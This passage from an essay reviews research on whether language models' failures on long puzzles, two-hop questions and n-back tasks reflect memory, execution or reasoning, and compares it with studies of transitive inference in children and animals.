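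Instead of asking models to list the moves, Lawsen asked for a short program that prints them. Several models did this very accurately for 15 disks, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are well known and probably in the training data. A model could indeed write one from memory, so the program is weak evidence of reasoning. It still suggests that the models had a correct method available, whether they worked it out or remembered it.

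A better way to separate the two is to supply the method and measure errors in carrying it out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, then a sequence of those words whose numbers they had to look up and add. The task requires no planning because the sequence specifies each step. The researchers measured the longest sequence each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

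| Model | Steps completed in one answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Models that answered without a chain of thought did far worse, and even the largest couldn't complete more than six steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models Apple tested also had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but failed to carry it through.

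They also found that the rate of slips isn't constant. When they planted wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns, models without a chain of thought made more mistakes later on, but Qwen3 models that used one were unaffected. The 99% example is therefore too simple, but it still shows why a sudden drop in accuracy needn't mean a sudden loss of ability.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested this explanation on the Tower of Hanoi. They labelled 10 disks in a random order, so that a memorised solution wouldn't work, and gave the models a rule for choosing the disk at each move. The rule is to write the move number in binary and count from the right to the first 1, which gives the disk's place in order of size, starting from the smallest. Move 12, for example, is 1100, where the first 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.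 Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. The decline closely followed a formula in which small errors in a model's internal calculations build up until they change a token.

Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out a different source of error, the partly random way models usually choose each token. When they switched off this randomness, DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed, at 8 disks instead of 9. But the errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe arise before the model chooses a token, so switching off the randomness wouldn't remove them. Raju and Netrapalli's formula fits the results well, but it has two adjustable numbers for each model and task, and the fit doesn't prove that these errors cause the collapse.

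Apple's own experiment with a supplied procedure can support either side. Shojaee and colleagues expected it to help, because following a method should be easier than finding one, and they took the lack of improvement as a further sign of weak reasoning. Yet if the models already had the method, supplying it would change nothing, and the slips would remain. (The procedure for the checkers puzzle was also less helpful than it sounds. It told the model to try moves and go back after a dead end, which left most of the search still to do.)

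Much of the disagreement is about what the test should measure. Shojaee and colleagues count carrying out logical steps as part of reasoning, so by their definition a slip at move 45 is a reasoning failure. Sinha and colleagues similarly define a reasoning task as planning the steps and then executing them, but they object to treating failed execution as an inability to reason. The puzzles also require the solver to remember where every disk is, which Apple calls working memory in its description of the task. A single score for the finished list of moves can't show whether planning, execution or memory failed.

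*LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy and makes it write down the position of the disks after every move. This design is more informative because researchers can see whether the model chose the wrong move or chose correctly but recorded the new position wrongly.

Slips are also easier to fix than a missing method. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that the MAKER system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER treats each move as a separate task and chooses it by a vote among several runs of a model, so one bad answer rarely matters. The success depended on the whole system and on how people divided up the work, but it would have been impossible if the model usually got individual moves wrong.

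Newer models can still fail at long puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. They report that accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. They assume that accuracy would decline gradually if a model were genuinely reasoning, and that a sudden collapse points to pattern matching. But they also calculate the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi by multiplying the success rates of the individual moves, which predicts a sudden collapse for any solver that occasionally makes a mistake.

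The mathematical work of the best models of late 2026 rules out the broad reading of Apple's result. Quanta Magazine notes that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in May 2026, and Claude's proof about invariant subspaces followed in December. A model that can do this may still make a mistake in a list of a thousand moves, as most mathematicians probably would. Apple's scores are still a useful measure of how reliably the models of early 2025 could carry out a long procedure without tools.

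### Low effort and scores below chance

A low score is evidence of inability only if the test-taker, whether a person or an AI, was trying. Memory clinics check for effort with tests that seem difficult but are easy for most patients. In one kind, the patient looks at 50 pictures and then has to pick each of them out of a pair. Someone who remembered nothing would guess and get about 25 right. Only about 3 in 100 people who were guessing would get 18 or fewer, so a score that low suggests, but doesn't prove, that the patient recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. Looking for scores below chance also misses anyone who holds back more carefully and gets 30 right.

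## Separating memory from reasoning in transitive inference and two-step questions

People can fail a reasoning problem because they have forgotten the facts it starts from. Developmental psychologists have studied this mostly by asking children to compare the lengths of sticks. A child sees that stick A is longer than stick B, and then that B is longer than C, but never sees A and C side by side. The child must then say whether A or C is longer. Working this out from the two comparisons, called the premises, is a transitive inference.

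Piaget thought children became able to make transitive inferences at about seven. Bouwmeester, Vermunt and Sijtsma (2007), in *Development and individual differences in transitive reasoning*, explain that he attributed younger children's failures to not understanding reversibility, the principle that if stick A is longer than stick B, then B must be shorter than A. A child who understands this can think of B as both shorter than A and longer than C, and so use B to connect A and C. Younger children, in Piaget's view, treat "long" as a fact about one stick rather than a relation between two.

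But a child who understood all this and forgot one of the comparisons would fail too. A child could also pass without any inference. Stick A was the longer one in its only pair, so a child who remembers A as "the long one" will give the right answer.

### Training children to remember the premises

Bryant and Trabasso (1971), in *Transitive Inferences and Memory in Young Children*, tried to deal with both problems. They taught children aged four to seven about five sticks, using the four neighbouring pairs (A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E). According to Wright (2020), in *Towards a resolution of some outstanding issues in transitive research*, training continued until the children answered 90% of the questions about these pairs correctly. The researchers then asked about pairs the children hadn't seen.

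The key comparison was between B and D. Each had been the longer stick in one pair and the shorter in another, so children couldn't answer correctly just by remembering one as "long" and the other as "short". Even the four-year-olds were right at least 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A perfect reasoner with the same memory would do about as well. Suppose a child answers 90% of the questions about each pair correctly. Half of all guesses are right, so this child remembers each premise about 80% of the time and guesses the rest. If the two memories are independent, the child remembers both premises 64% of the time. Inferring correctly in those cases and guessing in the other 36% would give a score of 82%.

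Bryant and Trabasso concluded that Piaget had mistaken forgetting for a lack of logic. Wright and Smailes (2015) report in *Factors and processes in children's transitive deductions* that this result has been hard to repeat with children of about four, and one later study needed five days to train them. Good memory also isn't always enough for correct inference. Bouwmeester and colleagues tested 409 Dutch schoolchildren and used a statistical model to group their patterns of answers. On the easiest version of the task, children with one pattern of answers remembered the premises almost perfectly (99% or better) but got only 36% to 46% of the inferences right, which is no better than guessing.

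### Pigeons and the value of a reward

Animals can pass the trained version too. In the first animal study, in 1977, squirrel monkeys did about as well as four-year-old children, and researchers have since reported some form of transitive inference in at least 20 species, according to *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*. The animals see the same four pairs, usually as pictures or colours, and get food for choosing the right item in each.

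Those rewards may explain the result without any inference. B and D each bring food in one of their two pairs, but B's other pair is with A, which always brings food, while D's is with C, which brings food only half the time. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes a theory called value transfer, in which the unrewarded item in a pair gains some of the rewarded item's value. If, for example, A is worth 1, B, C and D are worth .5 each, and a fifth of the rewarded item's value transfers, then B gains .2 from A and reaches .7, while D gains .1 from C and reaches .6. A pigeon that pecks at whichever item has the higher value will choose B.

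Experiments give this theory mixed support. Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues (2018), in *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-*, gave pigeons extra practice on the C–D pair alone. This distorted their performance on the training pairs, but they still preferred B to D. *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task* found that for three of four hens, success did not depend on how often each item had brought a reward. But honey bees showed no preference between B and D, and *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training* could explain their choices by learned values alone.

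Children who practise the same pairs repeatedly might also learn something like a value for each stick. Wright describes an experiment in which a five-year-old and two adults with a similar mental age learned two unconnected series. When asked to compare B from one series with D from the other, they chose B every time, although nothing they had learned linked the two.

Wright also found that seven-year-olds did better with three sticks and no training than with five sticks and a lot of training. Scores rose with age on the three-stick task, as we would expect of reasoning, but not on the five-stick task. Wright concludes that the trained task mostly measures learned associations and the untrained one measures deliberate reasoning. If so, the training that kept children from forgetting the premises in Bryant and Trabasso's test also gave them a way to pass it without inferring anything.

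### Whether children use the premises they remember

Piaget and Trabasso disagreed about logic, but both assumed that a child has to remember the premises to make the inference. In 1984 Charles Brainerd and Johannes Kingma tested this assumption and found that remembering the premises and making the inference were often statistically independent. In an informal survey of researchers, 71% thought that the two would be moderately or strongly correlated.

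To check whether remembering the premises and making the right inference are independent, a researcher records both for each child. These figures for 100 children are invented.

| | Inference right | Inference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers all the premises | 49 | 21 |
| Forgets at least one | 21 | 9 |

Of the 70 children who remember the premises, 49 (70%) make the right inference. Of the 30 who forget a premise, 21 (70%) also do. So P(T | M) = P(T), where T is a right inference and M is accurate memory. If the children needed to remember the premises to make the inference, the 30 who forgot one should have been guessing, and about 15 of them would have been right.

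Brainerd and Valerie Reyna explained such results with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store both the gist and the exact details of what they see, and prefer to reason from the gist. For example, a child might remember only that things get longer towards the right. On this view, the inference still depends on a memory, but not the one the researcher tested. According to *Explaining “Memory Free” Reasoning*, the theory's supporters accept that reasoning depends on accurate memory in some circumstances.

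The gist was unusually helpful in Brainerd and Kingma's task because the sticks lay in order of length. Chapman and Lindenberger (1992) argue in *Transitivity Judgments, Memory for Premises, and Models of Children's Reasoning* that children could therefore answer from position alone. In their earlier experiments, children tended to answer from position ("A is on the right") when it revealed the answer. When it didn't, they cited the premises, and the task became harder as the number of premises grew.

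Reyna and Brainerd replied that using a row of sticks doesn't show that a child can't make transitive inferences, any more than using scratch paper shows that someone can't add. Chapman and Lindenberger thought the row was more like a pile of counters, which lets someone find a total by counting instead of adding. The counters seem the better comparison, since a child who knows the rule about position never has to combine two premises.

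Memory and inference can also appear independent when some children do reason from the premises. Suppose 20 of the 100 children remember the premises and reason from them to the right answer, while the other 80 answer in some way unrelated to the premises. If the totals stay the same, about 51 children remember the premises and answer correctly, 19 only remember, 19 only answer correctly, and 11 do neither. The success rate is then 73% among children who remember the premises and 63% among those who don't, a difference that could easily be chance in a group this small. Chapman and Lindenberger calculate that about a third of the children would have to be reasoning from the premises before the usual test detected it. If 90% remembered the premises and 90% made the right inference, that share would rise to 64%. Training children until they remember nearly everything therefore makes this check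 much weaker, for the same reason that Columbia's selective admissions weakened Wissler's correlations.

The problem appears in their own data, from 120 children aged about seven to nine who did five tasks in which position was no help. With three sticks, 78% of the children who remembered the premises made the right inference, compared with 7 of the 17 who didn't. On the other four tasks, there was no significant link between remembering the premises and making the right inference. Yet in all 115 cases where a child cited every premise to justify an answer, the child had remembered them all and answered correctly. This is partly because a child can hardly cite a forgotten premise, but it suggests that a test on the whole group can miss a sizeable minority who use the premises.

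A strong link between memory and reasoning scores wouldn't be conclusive either. Attentive children would probably do better on both questions, and the scores tend to correlate for other reasons too.

A simpler way to reduce the role of memory is to keep the premises in front of the child. Wright and Smailes did this with picture cards and 117 children aged about six to eight. One card might show a sheep beating a horse in a race, and the other the horse beating a pig. The children found it much easier to name the item at the bottom of the order (here, the pig) than the one at the top (the sheep). Both answers depend on the same two cards, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the difference.

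### Facts that a language model can use in only one direction

A researcher can choose whether to put the premises in a language model's weights or in its context window. But a model may have learned a fact and still be unable to produce it when the question is framed in an unexpected way.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of this in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned models, or trained them further, on a small set of statements about invented celebrities. One example, quoted in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), is that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". When a model that had learned such a sentence was given the description and asked for the name, it was no more likely to give the right name than a random one.

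This looks a lot like the missing reversibility that Piaget saw in young children, but it depends heavily on how the model learned the fact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which is trained on a different kind of prediction task. GLM got about 80% of the same reversed questions right, and Llama got none. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names kept intact, and the models became far better at reversed questions.

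So the reversal curse seems to be a problem with storing or retrieving facts rather than a general inability to reverse a statement. A reasoning test should therefore first check that the model can produce each fact in the direction the problem requires.

### Two facts learned separately

To work out that the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is Yoko Ono, a model must combine two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that Ono was his spouse. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning. Famous people make poor test material because the song, Lennon and Ono appear together in so many texts that a model may remember the answer without combining the two facts.

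Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested two-hop reasoning with invented facts. In one of their 693 examples, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 of the examples, the training also included the two-hop question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?) and its answer, so that the models could learn how to answer such questions. They tested the models on the other 243, for which the training included only the separate facts.

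They then varied where the facts came from and whether the model could write out its steps. The last three rows of the table are for Llama 3 8B only.

| Condition | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One fact at a time | Store the fact and retrieve it | Nearly perfect |
| Facts learned separately, steps written out | Retrieve both facts, using the written name to find the second | High accuracy |
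| Facts learned separately, answer only | Retrieve both and combine them without writing anything | 0%, the level of chance |
| Facts learned in the same document, answer only | The same, or learn a direct link from Russ to Showing | Above zero |
| Both facts in the prompt, answer only | Find both in the text and combine them | Above zero |
| One invented fact and one real one, answer only | Retrieve both and combine them | About 20% |

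The first row is equivalent to Bryant and Trabasso's memory training. It shows that the models had stored the facts and could retrieve them one at a time, so forgetting can't explain the 0% in the third row. The second row shows that the same models could combine the facts if they wrote down the intermediate step, "Hay".

The order of the facts inside the model does not seem to explain the failure. A model processes text through a series of layers, each passing information only to later ones. If Hay's birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the city. But if the facts were arranged at random, they would be in the right order about half the time, and the model would score about 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training Llama's earlier layers on the marriages and its later layers on the birthplaces,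 and it still did no better than chance.

They suspect that the model represents Hay in two ways, because learning who Russ married teaches it to produce the name as an *answer*, whereas learning Hay's birthplace teaches it to use the name as part of a *question*. Writing "Hay" in the chain of thought would then turn the answer into part of a question. If so, the failure in the third row comes from retrieving the second fact from an unwritten clue rather than from combining the two facts. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

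The last row shows that at least one model can sometimes combine facts silently. Llama had to combine an invented fact it had learned, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, with a real one from its original training, such as who created that language. When asked for the facts separately, it got more than 99% of the invented ones right and about 65% of the real ones. Assuming that knowing one fact is unrelated to knowing the other, it would have scored about 64% on the two-hop questions if it had combined the facts whenever it knew both. It scored about 20%, roughly a third of that. Balesni and colleagues can't explain why one real fact makes such a difference.

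The result for facts in the same document is harder to interpret. Balesni and colleagues count it as successful silent reasoning, but they also suggest that the model may learn to associate Russ with Showing directly because the names occur close together. The model would then be recalling a stored answer, much like the one about Yoko Ono.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

If both facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to store them or retrieve them from its weights. If it then succeeds where it failed before, the earlier failure involved memory. If it still fails, and the prompt contains everything it needs, it is more likely having trouble using the facts. The same method can show whether a memory system failed to find the right information or the model failed to use it.

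But a tester who supplies only the two necessary facts has already done part of the reasoning by deciding which facts matter. Balesni and colleagues left some of that selection to the model by mixing the two facts with ten other pairs of facts in random order.

Extra text can greatly lower scores on two-step questions. *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) trained models of several designs from scratch and asked them two-step questions about years of birth, without letting them write out any steps. Only the largest models, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, got about half of the answers right. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Someone who saw only the scores from the longer version could therefore conclude that a model never takes both steps when it sometimes does.

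These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the result is weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do silently. The ability also matters when a model writes out its reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that can take two hops for each written step could reason twice as far in a chain of thought of the same length. Half of those hops would then be missing from the text researchers read to find out how the model reached its answer.

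## The n-back task in people and in language models

In the experiments on transitive inference, researchers tried to remove memory as an obstacle so that they could study reasoning. The n-back task, by contrast, is supposed to measure working memory. A person sees a series of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. The task dates from 1958, became the dominant memory test in brain imaging in the 1990s, and is now a common way to test the working memory of language models.

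### Scoring a 2-back sequence

In the 2-back version, a person must keep the last two letters in mind, compare the new letter with the older of the two, then drop the older letter and add the new one. The table shows this for eight letters. Its last column gives the answers of someone who misunderstands the instructions and compares each letter with the one just before it.

| Letter | Letter two back | Right answer | Answer under the 1-back rule |
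|---|---|---|---|
| T | none | no match | no match |
| K | none | no match | no match |
| T | T | match | no match |
| R | K | no match | no match |
| R | T | no match | match |
| H | R | no match | no match |
| R | R | match | no match |
| H | H | match | no match |

The second R in a row is a lure, a letter that repeats a recent one at the wrong distance. People who rely on familiarity will call it a match.

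A hit is a match that the person reports, and a false alarm is a non-match that the person reports as a match. The person in the last column has no hits out of three and one false alarm out of five, but gets half the answers right. The share of right answers is a poor measure because non-matches usually outnumber matches. If 8 letters out of 24 are matches, someone who always answers "no match" is right 67% of the time.

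Researchers therefore prefer a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which combines the two rates. It assumes that every letter produces some feeling of familiarity, that matches produce more of it on average, and that the person answers "match" whenever the feeling passes a cut-off. Suppose someone has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If familiarity follows a bell curve, the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations below the average for matches, because 80% of them pass it, and 1.28 standard deviations above the average for non-matches, because only 10% of them do. The distance between the two averages is d′, which here is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 standard deviations.

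A person who answers "match" more readily, with 90% hits and 20% false alarms, also has a d′ of 2.12. The two people differ only in their cut-off, which has nothing to do with memory. Someone who answers "match" equally often to matches and non-matches has a d′ of zero.

But d′ can't show why someone did badly. Over a long sequence, the person who follows the 1-back rule will answer "match" about equally often whether or not the current letter is the same as the one two back. Their d′ will be near zero, as would the d′ of someone who remembered nothing.

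### N-back and span tasks in people

N-back looks like a working memory test, but for years hardly anyone compared it with other working memory tests. Kane, Conway and colleagues (2007) made the comparison with 132 students in *Working Memory, Attention Control, and the N-Back Task*. (This is not the Kane who wrote about validity arguments.) The students did 2-back and 3-back tasks, with a new letter every three seconds. They also did operation span, a well-established test in which a person reads out an equation, says whether it is correct, and then reads out a word to remember. After two to five of these pairs, the person recalls the words in order. Psychologists call this a complex span task because people must remember one thing while working on another. The students also solved matrix puzzles, a standard measure of fluid reasoning.

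As expected, students in the 3-back task correctly rejected only 64% of lures, compared with 75% of ordinary non-matches. Doing well therefore requires resisting a misleading sense of familiarity, an ability that many theories treat as part of working memory.

However, sensitivity (a measure closely related to d′) on the 3-back task had a correlation with operation span of only .22 on ordinary trials and .17 on trials with lures. None of the 2-back scores correlated significantly with operation span. Noise in the scores doesn't explain much of the weakness of the 3-back correlations. The two sensitivity scores had reliabilities of .81 and .62, and if operation span had a reliability of .80, correcting for unreliability would raise the correlations only to about .27 and .24.

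The 3-back scores correlated .42 and .36 with scores on the matrix puzzles, so they did measure something. Operation span alone accounted for about 11% of the variation in puzzle scores, and adding 3-back sensitivity raised the total to 24%. If both tasks had mainly measured the same capacity, adding 3-back should have raised the total much less.

Kane and colleagues suspected that n-back and span tasks use memory in different ways. In an n-back task, people see a letter and judge whether it matches the one *n* places back, whereas in a span task they have to recall words without a prompt. Kane and colleagues cite a study in which people had to recall the word *n* places back, and their scores correlated about .50 with operation span. Changing the form of the answer therefore seems to have made a large difference, the kind of method effect that Campbell and Fiske warned about.

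Other studies also found weak correlations. In 2013 Redick and Lindsey combined the available correlations between n-back and complex span tasks, which ranged from −.07 to .50, and estimated an average of .20. They concluded that researchers can't use the two kinds of task interchangeably.

### Why two tests of one ability can correlate weakly

Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger (2014), in *A task is a task is a task*, accept that the correlations are low but argue that the tasks may still measure the same ability. Two scores can both depend on working memory and still correlate weakly, because each also depends on many things that have little to do with working memory. For example, skill at recalling lists in order helps on every span task, while fast reading helps only on the span task that uses sentences.

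To separate these influences, they gave nine tasks to 101 adults in their twenties or early thirties and 103 aged 65 to 80. Three were complex span tasks and two were 3-back tasks, one with digits and one with positions on a grid. In the other four, people repeatedly updated a remembered set of numbers or positions, or put letters or animals in order as they appeared. They then fitted a three-level model in which each task reflects a factor for its kind of task, such as n-back, and each of those factors reflects a general working memory factor.

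In the younger group, scores on the sentence-based span task (reading span) correlated only .09 with scores on the 3-back task with digits. The model shows why a low figure is unsurprising. To predict a correlation between two tasks, one multiplies the strengths of the links on the path between them, up from one task to working memory and down to the other:

.48 × .99 × .74 × .85 = .30

None of these links is very weak, but their product is small. By the same calculation, working memory accounts for about 40% of the variation in digit task scores, or (.74 × .85)², and about 23% of the variation in reading span scores. The complex span and n-back *factors*, which exclude anything specific to a single task, correlated .69 in both age groups.

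This is a good reason to doubt that a correlation of .20 proves the tasks measure different abilities. The exact figures are less certain, since the observed .09 is well below the predicted .30, and one version of the model gave an impossible correlation of 1.06 between two of the factors in the younger group. With about a hundred people in each group, estimates can easily be that far off.

Neither side would treat one n-back score as a measure of someone's working memory, so they agree more than they seem to. Schmiedek and colleagues recommend averaging several dissimilar tasks. They found that sets of three tasks that correlated less with one another tended to give a working memory factor that predicted reasoning better. This is Cronbach and Meehl's point that high internal consistency can lower validity. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the n-back task*, still describe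 how to interpret n-back as unsettled, because people have to update, maintain and select information at once.

### ChatGPT and a limit of three

Researchers began giving n-back to language models while this question was still open. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The test used 50 blocks each for 1-back, 2-back and 3-back, and every block had 24 letters, including 8 matches. Each message contained one letter, and the model had to reply "m" for a match or a dash for anything else.

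The model's d′ fell steeply from 1-back to 3-back, reaching about 1. Gong and colleagues had chosen that value as the threshold for a capacity limit, so they estimated the model's working memory capacity at about three, similar to that of people. They suggested that the limit might come from the model's architecture, and that n-back could serve as a benchmark of working memory. GPT-4 did far better, but they didn't test it beyond 3-back because of the cost, so the study can't show whether GPT-4 had a limit.

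The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. With a d′ of 1 and no preference for either answer, a test-taker would be right about 69% of the time, hardly better than the 67% they would get by always replying with a dash. The result also depended on how easy the letters were to read. When the researchers surrounded each letter with three to six punctuation marks and told the model to ignore them, its d′ was only about 1 even on the 1-back task. By the same rule, its capacity would be one letter, although it had no more letters to remember than before. Gong and colleagues compare this to how distractions impair people's working memory, but difficulty in picking out the letter would also lower d′.

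### Finding the task that the errors fit

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, doubted that GPT-3.5's low scores had much to do with capacity. The model might have misunderstood the task or lost track of it. Zero scores on Army Beta had also raised the concern that test-takers misunderstood the task. A psychologist would normally explain the task, run a short practice round and watch for confusion.

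Hu and Lewis used the same letter sequences, but after each letter the model had to write both the current letter and the letter *n* back, and then say whether they were identical. A wrong answer therefore showed which letter the model had used. Each test began with a complete worked example of 24 letters. The table gives the share of letters that four of the models retrieved correctly.

| Model | 1-back (%) | 2-back (%) | 3-back (%) |
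|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 51 | 43 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 57 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 99 | 93 |

They then rescored the answers as if the task had been a different one. If a model has forgotten the letters, its errors should be scattered and fit no other rule well, but if it has misunderstood the instructions, its answers should be nearly perfect under some other rule. For example, the person in the first table gets 4 out of 8 when scored on the 2-back task but 8 out of 8 when scored on the 1-back task.

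On the 2-back and 3-back tasks, almost all of Qwen's answers would have been correct for the 1-back task. In a separate practice session, the researchers gave it sequences of only four letters, corrected every mistake and showed it the right answers. After ten rounds it still hadn't given two correct responses in a row. Given the letters V, N, V, C, it once wrote that the letter two steps before C was V, which is the letter one step before. Forgetting is a very unlikely explanation for that error, because all four letters were still in its context.

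Gemma, whose scores were close to GPT-3.5's, started the 2-back task correctly and drifted towards 1-back about halfway through. Its earlier answers stayed in the conversation, so each mistake became a misleading example for the next letter. When the researchers replaced its earlier answers with 1-back answers, it was more likely to keep following the 1-back rule, despite the instructions and the worked example.

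Llama 3.1 70B understood the task. Hu and Lewis tested it up to 10-back, where it retrieved 57% of the letters and correctly judged 72% of them as identical or different. They then added worked examples that started with 1-back and built up to 10-back. Retrieval rose to 72% and correct judgments to about 85%, well above the 67% that always answering "different" would score. The examples added more than 200 letters to the context window, which should have lowered the scores if the model had been limited by how many letters it could hold.

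Errors that fit 1-back don't always mean that a test-taker has misunderstood the task. Someone who knows the 2-back rule but can recall only the most recent letter might compare each new letter with that one instead. The practice session makes this unlikely for Qwen, but Gemma's errors are harder to interpret. Gemma could do the task at first, so it apparently understood the rule and then failed to keep to it. Many psychologists regard keeping a goal in mind as part of working memory. By their definition, Gemma's drift is a working memory failure, though a different one from being able to hold only three letters.

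The test also needs an answer format that can reveal the mistake. When the only possible answers are "m" and a dash, as in the original study, a single reply fits several rules, and it takes many replies to tell which rule is being followed.

### A capacity limit when every letter stays visible

The models in both studies are long out of date, but the studies left open what would limit newer ones on this task. A person doing n-back has to remember the letters because each one disappears after half a second, whereas every letter stays in a language model's context window. The model can't run out of storage after three letters, so any limit would have to come from finding the right letter or using it.

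Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, found that a tiny transformer, the same basic architecture that large language models use, could be trained to solve working memory tasks perfectly. The architecture therefore doesn't force a limit, contrary to what Gong and colleagues had suggested. Large models trained on ordinary text still did worse as the memory load increased, and recent items interfered with their answers.

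In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), Dongyu Gong, first author of the ChatGPT study, looked for the source of such errors in 15 fairly small models. Gong gave the models three solved sequences and always showed the right answers to earlier letters, so that mistakes couldn't accumulate. The median d′ still fell from 2.57 on 1-back to 0.91 on 4-back and 0.52 on 6-back. On 2-back, the models typically labelled 79% of the nearest lures as matches, compared with 4% of other non-matches. Like Hu and Lewis, Gong also checked which rule the answers fitted best. The best-fitting rule differed from the instructed one in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models on 4-back or harder. Misunderstanding the task therefore doesn't explain the decline for most of these models.

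The models also usually found the right letter. A transformer gives every earlier position in the text a weight, called attention, that determines how much that position contributes to the next step. When a model missed a true match, the parts that contributed most to this task had usually given the right letter at least as much attention as its neighbours. They gave it less in only 7% to 16% of these misses. On lures, attention mostly went to the lure, but the model's internal activity still contained the information that the repeated letter was in the wrong place. Using this activity, a simple classifier correctly identified 95% of the lures that models had wrongly called matches on 2-back.

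Gong concluded that the models have the information but that other letters interfere when the models use it. To test this, Gong partly erased the identity of every earlier letter except the right one from the models' internal activity. This raised d′ by a median of 0.60, while sharpening the models' attention raised it by only 0.05. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, improved from a d′ of 1.60 to 3.38 on 3-back, which is higher than its normal score on 2-back.

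That is strong evidence that the other letters cause many of the errors. But the experimenter had to know which letter was the right one in order to spare it, so blurring the others also partly selected that letter for the model. A model could then succeed by finding any clear copy of the current letter, without counting back. The improvement may therefore be larger than the effect of removing interference alone.

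Models can still fail to follow the task instructions. In *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B and a version that can see images a spatial n-back task, in which an X moves around a grid. The models' answers fitted 1-back best on both the 2-back and 3-back tasks. In Gong's study, a model of the same size and family gave answers that fitted the instructed rule on 2-back with letters. One of several differences between the studies is that Liang and colleagues gave only a brief instruction, without solved examples. The text-only model also misread the X's position in many single grids, including 45% of the largest ones. Misreading probably wasn't the main cause of its n-back errors, though, because scores tended to be higher on larger grids.

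### The same models on other memory tests

N-back correlates weakly with complex span tasks in people. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six language models several of the classic tests, and models that performed like people on one of these two tasks did not do so on the other. The human figures are rough estimates from earlier studies.

| Task | Six models (% correct) | People (% correct) |
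|---|---|---|
| 2-back | 68–89 | 91 |
| 3-back | 67–85 | 75 |
| Operation span | 92–99 | 53 |
| Reading span | 66–98 | 48 |
| Repeating 50 digits | 99–100 | 0 |
| Reversing 15 digits | 0–83 | 0 |

De Langis and colleagues conclude that the models generally have a larger working memory capacity than people. But if the words in a span task remain in a model's input, the model can copy them, while a person has to remember them during the next equation, so the two are doing different tasks. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, found a similar pattern in 54 models, which beat people at repeating nine digits but were much worse at reversing three. They caution that such scores are not estimates of capacity, because the digits remain visible.

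Scores also depend heavily on how researchers give the test. Llama 3.1 70B retrieved 99% of the letters on 2-back for Hu and Lewis, but got 82% of the answers right for de Langis and colleagues, who used thirty different wordings of the prompt and a compressed version of the model. This 17-point difference is nearly as large as the 21-point range across all six models on this task.

The models' n-back results also seem less human-like in detail. Like people, the models that Hou and colleagues tested answered "match" more often to lures than to ordinary non-matches. But on 2-back they answered "match" to 33% of ordinary non-matches, compared with 7% for people. Their rates of answering "match" to true matches and to lures differed by only 5 percentage points, compared with 37 for people. Only the three models that wrote out their reasoning first exceeded the human gap. A model that does this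 can list the last few letters before it answers. Hu and Lewis found that making models list the letters sharply improved retrieval, even for the weakest models, but they regarded this as a different task because people have no time to recite the letters.

Tests that require a model to *change* the information may be closer to what psychologists mean by working memory. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that 15 leading models repeated digits almost perfectly but did very badly at reversing them. However, reversing digits, like solving the Tower of Hanoi, tests both memory and the ability to follow a procedure step by step.

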